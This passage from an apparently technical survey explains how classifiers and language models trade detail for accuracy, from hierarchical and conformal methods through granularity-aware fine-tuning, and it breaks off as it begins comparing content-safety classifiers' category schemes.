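Climbing has an advantage over Max-Coverage. Raising its threshold never turns a true answer into a false one, because every category above a true one is also true. Max-Coverage can do so because it can jump to another branch. Raising its threshold from 0.28 to 0.35 changes the report on the lesion from "nevus" to "malignant". This corrects a dangerous mistake if the lesion is a melanoma, but if it is a nevus, a developer who asked for more caution gets a false answer.

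### Trading detail for accuracy

A threshold doesn't show how much detail is worth giving up for a given gain in accuracy. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, made that exchange explicit. In their method, a correct answer earns a reward that depends on the category, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An answer counts as correct if it is the true leaf or any category above it. The reward they use is information gain, measured in bits:

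r(v) = log₂(number of leaves in the tree / number of leaves under v)

This is the amount by which a correct answer reduces the uncertainty if all the leaves were equally likely beforehand. With seven leaves, a single diagnosis is worth 2.81 bits, "malignant" 1.22, "benign" 0.81 and "lesion" 0. The system reports the category with the highest value of

(r(v) + λ) × p(v)

where λ is a bonus for being right at any level of detail. If λ is 0, the system maximises the information it can expect to give. As λ grows, the differences in information matter less, until the root wins because it is always right. On the malignancy tree, the scores for the lesion are:

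| Category | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | **0.84** | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Malignant | 0.73 | **1.33** | 1.93 |
| Benign | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Lesion | 0 | 1.00 | **2.00** |

The answer changes from "nevus" to "malignant" when λ passes about 0.36, and then to "lesion" at about 1.83. On the cell-of-origin tree, the system never reports "nevus". "Melanocytic" scores 0.99 at λ = 0 and has the highest score until the root overtakes it at about λ = 2.21.

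Developers set an accuracy target, and the algorithm searches for the λ that just meets it on a set of labelled images by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Deng and colleagues prove that this finds the most informative classifier that meets the target, provided that the probabilities vary enough from image to image. If many images had identical probabilities, their classifications would all change at the same λ, and accuracy could jump past the target.

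Image classifiers were poor in 2012, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On a set of 57 kinds of animals and vehicles, an ordinary classifier was right 39.1% of the time. With no accuracy target, the new rule was right 58.3% of the time and gave slightly more correct information on average (41.2% of the maximum, compared with 39.1% for the ordinary classifier). With a target of 90%, it named an exact kind for 27% of the images and one of five everyday categories, such as "dog", for 49%. On a set of 1,000 classes with the same target, it gave an exact answer for 28% of the images, an intermediate category for 55%, and the root category, "entity", for 17%.

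Backing off to a broader category also helps with classes that are missing from the training data. Deng and colleagues removed five classes, including German shepherd and ambulance, from training and tested their system on pictures of those classes. An ordinary classifier gets every such picture wrong, but theirs often gave a correct broader category.

### Plotting errors against detail

An accuracy target picks out one compromise between accuracy and detail. Goren and colleagues instead draw the whole range of compromises as a risk-coverage curve. Risk is the share of answers that are false. Coverage here means the amount of detail in an answer, whether or not it is true:

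coverage(v) = 1 − log(leaves under v) / log(leaves in the tree)

Coverage is Deng and colleagues' information gain divided by its maximum, so a leaf has a coverage of 1 and the root 0. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, which shows the average risk and coverage over a set of test images. For example, one large network had a risk of 13% when it always named a leaf. With a threshold of 0.77, its risk fell to 4% and its average coverage to 0.80. The area under the curve summarises a system's performance, and a smaller area is better.

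By this measure, "melanocytic" has a coverage of 0.64 and "malignant" has a coverage of 0.44, because "melanocytic" covers two leaves and "malignant" covers three. A developer comparing the two trees by coverage would therefore prefer the label that is less useful to the doctor.

Goren and colleagues tested 1,115 networks trained on the ImageNet photographs. They compared both rules with plain selective classification, which rejects an image when the best leaf is uncertain. Max-Coverage reduced the area under the curve by an average of 6.9%, and Climbing by 14.9%. For six networks trained to identify species, the reductions were 10.5% and 23.9%. They suggest that Climbing does better because developers mostly train networks to pick the right leaf, so the best leaf is a good place to start. That seems plausible for photographs of animals and objects, but the best leaf is a bad place to start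 for a lesion like the one in the running example.

Goren and colleagues also propose a way to set the threshold. For each labelled image in a calibration set, the algorithm finds the lowest threshold at which the answer becomes true. It then sorts these values and, for a target accuracy of 95%, takes the one about 95% of the way up. They prove that the accuracy will be within a certain margin of the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. The proof requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images.

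With 5,000 calibration images and a 95% target, this method missed the target by an average of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for Deng and colleagues' algorithm. The two methods kept similar amounts of detail at targets of 90% and 95%. At 99%, the older method's average coverage was 0.22 and the newer one's was 0.40, down from 0.76 at 95%. Even the newer method therefore lost nearly half of its detail between the 95% and 99% targets, although the networks were far better than those of 2012.

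### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee of a different kind. It produces a set of possible answers, and coverage now means the probability that the set contains the truth. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, apply it to trees by limiting the reported set to the leaves under one category, or under a small number of categories. The guarantee is

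P(the true leaf is in the reported set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the developer will accept. It holds for any classifier, however poor, and any number of calibration cases. The condition is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent cases from the same clinic and camera would satisfy it, but a new camera could break it.

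The probability is also an average over all cases, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a particular patient or diagnosis. If 5% of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, a system could leave the true diagnosis out of the set for every melanoma and still have 95% coverage.

The version that reports a single category works much like Climbing. For each calibration case, it climbs from the most probable leaf until it reaches a category that contains the truth, then records that category's probability. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th lowest of these probabilities. For a new case, it climbs until the category's probability reaches the threshold. Both stages include a random adjustment that sometimes makes the system stop one step lower. Without this adjustment, the reported categories contain the truth more often than the target requires and become very large.

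In the skin lesion example, the adjustment can make the system report cancers as benign. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the threshold is 0.90, the system moves up from "nevus" through "benign" to "lesion", and then a random draw sends it back to "benign" one time in six. For lesions with these seven probabilities, the set contains the true class exactly the intended 90% of the time. But 60% of the lesions reported as "benign" are malignant, and these cancers account for all of the permitted 10% of errors.

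A single category can also be very broad. In an example from Mortier and colleagues, a photograph showed a yellow wildflower, *Lotus corniculatus*, and the smallest single category that met the requirement was the root, with all 1,000 species. When the system could combine up to three categories, it reported three species, one of them correct. The table shows the average number of leaves in the reported sets, with a target of 90%. The last column is for an ordinary conformal method that ignores the tree and can list any leaves.

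| Data | Leaves in the tree | One category | Up to three categories | Any list of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 93 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Wikipedia texts | 219 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Photographs of objects | 256 | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| Photographs of plants | 1,000 | 521 | 390 | 44 |

All three methods met the target, so the drawback of using the tree's own categories is the extra leaves they include. They include very many for the plants, where the underlying classifier was right only 42% of the time. However, a reader may not get much from a list of 44 species scattered over the whole tree.

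For the lesion, an answer with two categories could be "malignant or nevus", which has a probability of 0.90. That answer doesn't settle whether to do a biopsy either, but at least the doctor sees that cancer is possible.

### Short answers or narrow ones

Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, let the developer decide how to balance the length of an answer against its breadth. Their method looks for the answer that minimises

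number of categories listed + β × number of leaves they cover

while keeping the conformal guarantee. It first finds every way of dividing the leaves into non-overlapping categories from the tree. The malignancy tree has five. The system can use the root alone, or it can keep the malignant group whole or split it into leaves, and do the same with the benign group. The method makes a conformal set for each division, using a threshold strict enough to cover all of them at once, and reports the cheapest set.

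Suppose the threshold admits any category with a probability of at least 0.10. The seven separate diagnoses then give a list of four (nevus and the three malignant ones), with a penalty of 4 + 4β. Merging the malignant diagnoses gives "malignant or nevus", with a penalty of 2 + 4β. The root, "lesion", has a penalty of 1 + 7β. The system therefore reports "malignant or nevus" if β is above 1/3, and "lesion", which gives the doctor no information, if β is below 1/3.

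On ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, with a target of 98%, this method shortened the average list from 11.0 entries to 3.7, but the shorter lists covered an average of 86 classes instead of 11. On recordings from ten genres of music, with a target of 90%, the average list shrank from 3.3 entries to 1.3 but covered 4.6 genres instead of 3.3.

The number of possible divisions grows extremely fast with the size of the tree. A tree with two branches at every fork and 32 leaves has 458,330. For ImageNet, the researchers therefore considered only one division per level of the tree. This restriction kept the guarantee but could miss the answer with the lowest loss.

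It is still unclear whether people prefer such lists. In a preliminary user study, den Hengst and colleagues acted as the participants and compared the two kinds of list for 500 random examples from the photographs and a set of Wikipedia texts. They preferred the hierarchical list for 71% of the photographs and 57% of the texts, with only fair to moderate agreement among themselves. They knew which lists came from their own method because those lists were shorter, and they acknowledge this bias. The study also measured only which list they preferred, and a doctor could prefer a short list but make a worse decision with it.

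A system can also report a separate set of possible categories for each level. Pérez-Jove, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction*, try this for identifying a device's operating system from network traffic. Their levels are the family, such as Windows, the major version and the minor version. Calibrating each level separately gives smaller sets, but they can contradict each other. For example, the set of families might contain only Windows while the set of versions includes Android 11. Building a set of minor versions and then adding the major versions and families they belong to avoids contradictions, but tends to make the sets at those higher levels larger.

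The researchers recommend the smaller sets for human investigators, who can cope with an occasional contradiction, and the consistent ones for automated rules. They also note that the family may be enough to decide whether to admit a device to a network, while finding its security weaknesses often requires the version. Both decisions may concern the same device and traffic, so uncertainty alone can't determine the right level of detail.

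### Insects and other wildlife

Biologists have reason to want systems that can retreat to a broader category. Field cameras take huge numbers of pictures, many too poor for anyone to identify the species, and a record of "beetle" may still be useful. Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, trained a system on pictures from a device that films insects as they pass unharmed through a trap. The videos came from four grassland sites in Germany. The system's category tree has 34 categories on up to five levels, and a category's place in it depends partly on how many pictures were available.

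The system picks the most plausible path down the tree, then starts at the bottom of that path and moves up until a category's confidence score is above 0.6. It scores each category separately rather than summing scores over the leaves. In the table, coverage is the share of pictures with a known category at a given level for which the system committed to an answer at that level.

| Level | Example | Pictures tested | Coverage | Correct when committed |
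|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insect | 76,384 | 100% | 98.8% |
| 2 | Diptera (flies) | 73,805 | 93.8% | 83.2% |
| 3 | Brachycera | 66,046 | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| 4 | Muscomorpha | 42,676 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| 5 | Hoverfly | 38,377 | 92.5% | 82.3% |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily from top to bottom, partly because the levels include different pictures. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased accuracy at the levels below the first to 85–92%, but reduced coverage to 77–89%.

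The system did much worse on some groups than its averages suggest. The first level has only two categories, insects and arachnids, and the system always chooses one. It recognised just 16% of the arachnids and called the rest insects. For the superfamily of leaf beetles, it committed itself at the third level on 73.5% of the pictures and was wrong every time. A threshold offers little protection against such errors because the system is confident when it makes them. The collection had only four specimens of this superfamily, two used for training and two for testing, and they looked quite unlike one another.

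The number of pictures also overstates the evidence, because one insect can appear in thousands of them. All the test pictures of March flies, for example, came from 95 seconds of video of a single fly. Mahfoud and colleagues tested the system on recorded pictures from the field and have not yet combined it with the detection, tracking and counting that live monitoring would need.

The category tree limits what a retreat can achieve. For example, hoverflies look like wasps but can't sting. The system classified 5.6% of the hoverflies as wasps and 9.0% of the wasps as hoverflies. The two belong to different orders, so the narrowest category that contains both is "insect", at the top of the tree. A system that is unsure which of the two it has seen must retreat to "insect" to be certain of being right, which doesn't tell someone worried about being stung whether the insect can sting.

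Google's *SpeciesNet* has been in practical use for longer. It identifies animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras and has more than 2,000 labels, including species, broader groups, "blank" and "vehicle". If the score for a species is too low, SpeciesNet "rolls up" the label to the first broader group with a good score, which may be a genus, a family or just "animal". Google's documentation states that giving a confident broader label is better than risking the wrong species.

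The program can also roll up a label because of location, regardless of confidence. If the user enters the country and the most likely species doesn't occur there, the program moves to a broader group that does. For example, it would replace "kangaroo" with a less specific label in England. The output file still lists the five highest-scoring labels alongside the final one, so a reviewer can see which label the program replaced.

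Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that SpeciesNet has run on the Wildlife Insights platform since 2019. In tests on camera projects that Google had kept out of the training data, it named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct. Out of every 100 answers, about 78 were correct species names, 5 were wrong species names and 17 were less specific labels. Birch and Morris don't report how many of the less specific labels were correct. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game uses SpeciesNet for a first pass, and people then check the results.

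In *Making Every Label Count*, Brust, Barz and Denzler (2020) trained a classifier on a mixture of broad and specific labels but made it always answer with one of the most specific, on the grounds that "bird" doesn't help the user. That is true for a survey of bird species, but "bird" is enough for someone filtering out pictures with no birds in them.

### Rewarding the detail that changes a decision

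All of these systems choose the level of detail mainly from the classifier's uncertainty and the shape of the tree, though SpeciesNet's rules for blank pictures also reflect the harm that missing an animal can cause. Deng and colleagues' formula works with any non-negative reward, so a developer can replace information gain with the value of a correct label to the person who has to act.

In the biopsy example, missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The reward could therefore be 20 for a correct label within the malignant group, 1 for a correct label within the benign group, and 0 for a category that mixes the two. For the lesion on the malignancy tree, with λ at 0, "malignant" scores 20 × 0.60 = 12, "melanoma" 5, "benign" 0.40 and "nevus" 0.30. The system reports "malignant", as it would for any lesion with a probability of malignancy above 1/21, the cut-off calculated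 earlier. It does not narrow the label to "melanoma", which has the same reward as "malignant" but is less probable.

The label "malignant" then no longer means that a lesion is probably malignant. A lesion with a 0.10 probability of malignancy gets that label, with a score of 2.0 against 0.9 for "benign", although nine out of ten such lesions are harmless. "Biopsy" would be a more accurate label. An accuracy target would also work against the reward. With λ at 2, "benign" scores 2.7 against 2.2 for "malignant", and a doctor who trusts the label would leave the lesion alone.

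A better reward can't make up for a missing category. On the cell-of-origin tree, "melanocytic" and "keratinocytic" now have a reward of zero, so the system has to choose among the separate diagnoses and the small "other" group. For the running example it reports "melanoma", which leads to the right action even though the diagnosis is probably wrong. But suppose a lesion has a probability of 0.02 for each of the three malignant diagnoses and 0.94 for nevus. "Nevus" scores 0.94 and each cancer only 0.40, so the system reports "nevus" and the doctor doesn't take a biopsy. The malignancy tree groups the three cancers under "malignant", which scores 20 × 0.06 = 1.2, so the doctor takes the biopsy this lesion needs.

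## How specific language models make their answers

The classifiers in the previous chapter back off along a predefined tree of labels. A language model that answers in free text has no such tree. When asked for a person's date of birth, it can give a day, a year or a century, and it may give more detail than it can get right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT in December 2023 when Mark Bils, a professor, was born. The answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so only the year was right in these answers.

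The usual ways of scoring models encourage guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if a mistake and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. Many tests also compare the answer with a single reference answer at the finest level of detail, so a model that replies "1958" scores no better than one that makes up an exact date.

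A model that is unsure of the day could hedge and say "probably 22 March 1958". This still gives the full date, and Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, object that it doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. The model could instead answer "1958", which leaves out the uncertain part and states the year without a hedge. Declining to answer omits even the year, which the model had right. A model can also combine a hedge with a less specific answer, as in "1958, probably in the spring".

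### Accepting answers at several levels

Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with accepted answers at several levels of detail. They started with existing questions about people, places and works, and looked up short descriptions of the answers in Wikidata, a public database. A language model then used the descriptions to write broader answers. For "Who is the author of *The Adding Machine*?", the accepted answers are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The researchers checked 124 questions by hand and found that all the added answers were true, but some only repeated information from the question, such as "a music label" when the question was which music label represents a singer.

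An answer counts as accurate if it matches any accepted answer. A separate informativeness score is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the answer's place in the list from finest to broadest. The finest answer scores 1, and the chosen value of λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get broader.

They also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to produce broader answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the system then uses a second prompt to get the most specific answer consistent with all of the replies. For Bils, that answer is "1958". If the replies have nothing meaningful in common, the system answers "I don't know".

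The medium-sized version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, got half of its ordinary answers wrong and about 5% right at a broader level. DRAG and prompts that let the model say "I don't know" both reduced the wrong answers to between 35% and 37%. The prompts did this by leaving up to 20% of the questions unanswered, while DRAG left 7% unanswered and gave a correct broader answer to 20%. DRAG also stayed accurate on obscure people and places, where accuracy at the finest level of detail fell steeply.

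Some of that success may come from guessing, because broad answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

### Training a model on what its answers share

DRAG needs several answers to every question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to give a suitable level of detail in a single answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* had already shown in 2025 that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) can make a model's claims less specific when its confidence is low.

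Ellinger and Groh asked language models when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died. Each model answered each training question 20 times, and a program found the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers supported. For example, 20 different days in 1879 all support "1879", and a mixture of German cities supports "Germany". The researchers rewrote the model's answers to give only this shared value, then fine-tuned the model on them. If at least 16 answers contained a usable date or place but no value had 16 supporting answers, they trained the model to answer "I don't know". They did not use the true dates or places to choose these training answers.

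Questions from GRANOLA-EQ carried 5% of the weight in training. The researchers gave the model the correct answer at each level of detail, along with 20 wrong ones. They then trained it on the most detailed correct answer that it ranked above all the wrong ones, provided it had also ranked the correct answer above them at every broader level.

To score the results, they defined a utility:

- G(level) for a correct answer
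- 0 for no answer
- −1 for a wrong answer

G measures how much the answer narrows down the possibilities:

G(level) = log(Ω₀ / Ω(level)) / log(Ω₀ / Ω(finest))

Ω₀ is the range of possibilities before the answer, and Ω(level) is the range that remains after it. For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years and the finest level is a day. For places, Ω is the number of cities still possible.

| Date | G | Place | G |
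|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Country | 0.51 |
| Year | 0.54 | Region | 0.80 |
| Month | 0.73 | City | 1.00 |
| Day | 1.00 | | |

Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of getting the year right and a 0.30 chance of getting the day right. Giving the day has an expected utility of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and giving the year has 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46. With these values, the day is the better answer only if its probability is more than about 77% of the year's. Vaguer answers need a higher probability to be better than no answer, because they gain less utility when right but lose as much when wrong. The probability must be above 0.50 for a day, 0.65 for a year and 0.85 for a century.

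The four models ranged from 1.2 billion to 31 billion parameters. Ellinger and Groh compared the fine-tuned versions with DRAG and with a simpler method, which reduced every answer from the model before fine-tuning to the same level of detail, such as the year. They chose that level afterwards to give the highest utility on the test questions, which made the simpler method harder to beat. The table shows average utility multiplied by 100.

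| Model and question | Untrained | Best fixed level | DRAG | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
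| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning beat the best fixed level of detail for the three smaller models on questions about both dates and places. But with only about 160 people in the test, the advantage was statistically clear in just three of the six comparisons: Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places. For Gemma, cutting every date down to the year worked clearly better than fine-tuning.

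Much of the benefit came from avoiding mistakes. Ellinger and Groh recalculated the scores with no penalty for wrong answers, and the fine-tuned models then did worse on places than those without fine-tuning in all four cases. Ministral's score dropped from 43.9 to 11.1. Whether fine-tuning helped therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies between users.

A control experiment with LFM suggests that the benefit came from agreement among the answers. When the researchers fine-tuned LFM on single answers, rewritten in the same way but left at their original level of detail, it scored slightly lower than it had before fine-tuning.

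The models also answered kinds of question that were absent from their training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. The share of correct answers rose for all four models, including from 20% to 53% for Qwen and from 25% to 36% for Gemma. About a fifth of Qwen's answers were correct but no more informative than "an author" or "someone". After training, Gemma declined to answer only 3% of these questions, down from 51%, but its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 16-of-20 rule led Gemma to answer too often. Only 105 of its 4,339 training answers about people were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM.

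On these new questions, fine-tuning was more likely to make a model's answer broader when the model had been less confident before fine-tuning. The models had therefore learned more than a habit of being vague. The experiments covered only short factual questions in English, with one main training run per model.

### Measuring detail without a ladder of levels

Most answers, unlike dates and places, have no ready-made levels of detail. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the level of detail in any text. An existing model places phrases inside a ball, with broad concepts near the centre and narrow ones near the edge. The program measures a phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference phrases. A second model, trained on GRANOLA-EQ, turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for broader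 phrases. For a sentence, the program averages the scores of its parts.

"Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

Granuscore still depends indirectly on a taxonomy, because it places phrases using a model trained on WordNet, the database of English nouns used in the earlier photograph tests. But it can also score phrases that are not in WordNet, which is an advantage because looking up depths directly in WordNet worked for only 18% of the answers in the test.

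When two accepted answers to the same GRANOLA-EQ question differed in level, Granuscore ordered them correctly 89% of the time. But those levels came from a language model, and Ellinger and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no dedicated study of human judgments. Ellinger and Groh later ran one. Two people compared pairs of answers from untrained and fine-tuned models and resolved disagreements by discussion. For 162 pairs, they judged one answer finer or the two equal. The table shows how often each automatic method gave the same verdict. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

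| Method | Same verdict as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |
| Counting words | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count combined | 70% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a language model | 75% | 0.57 |

Counting words did better than Granuscore alone. This test was harder than the one on GRANOLA-EQ, which left out equal pairs, because people judged about half of the pairs to be equal. Even so, a program that called every pair equal would have matched people 49% of the time. Granuscore seems useful for comparing averages over many texts, but too unreliable to decide whether a single answer is detailed enough. People find the task hard too, and the two annotators agreed on only 68% of the full set of 200 pairs before their discussion.

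### Training for more detail

Text models often give exact dates that they can't support, but vision-language models tend to be too general. They say "flower" when they could have said "daisy", much as people prefer basic-level names. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, tested Qwen2.5VL-7B on photographs of flowers, food and pets, and on harder sets of cars and aircraft. For the cars and aircraft, 75% of its answers were correct but much broader than the reference.

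When the model answered each question about flowers, food and pets 64 times, its best attempt was at least as specific as the reference for 74% of the pictures, compared with 40% for a single attempt. Angheben and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably express it. This may overstate what the model knows, because they picked the best attempt by comparing it with the right answer, and one of 64 attempts could be right by luck.

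SpeciaRL trains a model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model names each picture ten times, and a language model grades the names on a scale from wrong, through generic, to exact. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if it is at least as specific as the best of the ten, and all other answers earn 0. For example, if the model's best attempt at a picture of a golden-winged warbler is "warbler", then "warbler" earns 1 and "bird" earns 0. If its best attempt is "bird", then "bird" earns 1, so the model has no reason to guess a species.

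Angheben and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 photographs of birds and tested it on the other subjects. The detail score in the table is the average over answers that weren't wrong, counting an exact name as 1, a close parent category as 0.75, a generic name as 0.5 and a refusal as 0.25.

| Version | Flowers, food, pets: detail | Not wrong | Cars, aircraft: detail | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
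| Untrained | 0.74 | 84.6% | 0.56 | 91.9% |
| Prompted to "be specific" | 0.82 | 83.2% | 0.65 | 89.0% |
| Rewarded only for exact or finer names | 0.88 | 78.5% | 0.83 | 83.3% |
| SpeciaRL | 0.92 | 84.8% | 0.82 | 85.5% |

After training, the model gave more detailed answers on the easier pictures without making more mistakes. On cars and aircraft, wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. Someone who relies on knowing the exact aircraft model may accept that increase, since the untrained system rarely gave that detail. The extra detail doesn't help someone who only needs to know that the picture shows an aircraft.

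Tying the reward to the best attempt may matter less than giving some credit for broader answers. A simpler scheme gave a reward of 1 for an exact name, 0.75 for a close parent category and 0.5 for a generic name. On flowers, food and pets, it scored 0.88 for detail, and 87.4% of answers were not wrong. The harmonic mean of the two measures was 0.878, compared with 0.883 for SpeciaRL.

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) also trained language models to give finer answers. If a model's answer was correct but broad, they trained it on an answer from the next finer level, and if it was wrong, they trained it to decline. A further stage used a reward of 1/√j for a correct answer at level j (where 1 is the finest), 0 for declining and −1 for a mistake. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2.

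That reward closely resembles Ellinger and Groh's utility, although one team wanted more detail and the other less. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, the finest answer is worth giving only if it is at least 85% as probable as the answer one level up. The more important difference is the source of the training answers. Cohen and colleagues supply finer facts from a dataset, while Ellinger and Groh mostly use answers the model already gives consistently, partly because earlier research found that teaching a model new facts can make it invent more.

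A model that copies the level of detail common in its training text can be too specific about dates and too general about flowers. Yona and colleagues suspect that models give full dates because that format is common in the training text, and Angheben and colleagues suggest that models use generic names because those are more frequent. If both are right, the level of detail a model usually gives is a poor guide to the level it can get right.

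### Replacing single claims in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, of which only a few are doubtful. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) extend the idea behind their image classifier to such answers. Their system splits an answer into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of broader versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version above a confidence threshold, or drops the claim if none passes. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

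One of their examples is a 2023 error by Google's Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "very first" would have left a true and still informative sentence.

The coverage formula used for the trees also measures how much information remains, but here it counts people or things in Wikidata instead of leaves. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844), or 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28.

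Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on questions from many fields. They again compared the areas under risk-coverage curves, where risk is now the share of false claims. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, making claims broader reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction, 36%, was for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

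But readers may not prefer the edited answer. In 100 comparisons of overall usefulness, language-model judges chose the edited answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, they chose the original 12 times and the edited answer 3 times. The two versions were often about equally correct, and the original had more detail. The better a model is, the more true detail an editor may remove for each error it catches.

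*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with three options for each claim: keep it, replace it with one broader version, or leave it out. The program checks each version against the available evidence instead of relying on the model's own confidence. If the evidence shows that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva but doesn't give the year, the program keeps Geneva and drops the year. The researchers applied it to 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions. They scored a supported original claim as 1, a supported broader one as 0.6, an omission as 0 and an unsupported claim as −1.

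| Treatment of the draft | Supported claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Show the whole answer or nothing | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, broaden or delete | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers is wasteful. The last two rows differ little, though, and judging from the totals, the program broadened only about 260 claims, or 2%. Deletion alone accounts for over four-fifths of the improvement on the draft. The thresholds mattered more than the option to broaden. The same three options scored only 0.852, hardly better than leaving the draft unchanged, when the thresholds were fixed instead of chosen on separate examples.

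### When confidence is the wrong guide

Most of these methods choose the level of detail from the model's confidence or the evidence, not from how the answer will be used. A clerk who has to enter a full date of birth on a form can't use "1879", even if a general formula assigns the year some value. "Probably 14 March 1879" may be more helpful because the clerk can look up that date in a register. Someone checking whether a customer is over 18 usually needs only the year of birth, but needs the full date if the customer turns 18 this year.

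A rule based on agreement can produce an answer that is too general or too specific. Suppose a language model examines the photograph of the skin lesion 20 times and its answers follow the seven probabilities in the running example. About 12 answers would be one of the three malignant diagnoses and eight would be a benign one. Neither group reaches the 16 that Ellinger and Groh's rule requires, so the rule gives only "skin lesion", which leaves out the 60% chance of cancer. For another lesion, 18 answers might be "nevus" and two "melanoma". The rule would then give "nevus", even though a 10% chance of melanoma is more than enough to justify a biopsy under the losses used earlier.

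An answer can also satisfy the rule while giving almost no information. Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave Fuping, Shaanxi, as Xi Jinping's birthplace, while the reference answer is Beijing. After fine-tuning, it gave "the People's Republic of China", which all 20 sampled answers supported. The new answer is true, but most people who ask the question already know it.

Agreement among answers doesn't guarantee truth either. All 20 of Gemma's sampled answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. Fine-tuning shortened "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which is just as wrong but may look more careful. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines self-consistent errors as wrong answers that a model repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 further samples. Examining the model's internal states may not help, since *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*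 (2025) reports that they mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. More samples from the same model would probably repeat Urey's wrong birth year, so catching the error requires outside evidence, such as a biography or a register of births.

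## When different models use different category schemes

A second model can help catch the first one's mistakes, but only if someone can compare their answers, which is difficult when each model has its own list of categories. Content-safety classifiers, also called guard models or guardrails, are a good example because many organisations have built them separately for much the same job. They classify a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Most also assign unsafe text to a category of harm, and that category can determine whether a platform deletes the text, bans the user or calls in a specialist.

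### One message in five schemes

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audits the published definitions of 174 categories in 17 schemes. It counts 14 categories for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, 13 for OpenAI's moderation model and 4 for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. The schemes differ even on a topic as familiar as self-harm.

| System | Categories in all | Where self-harm belongs |
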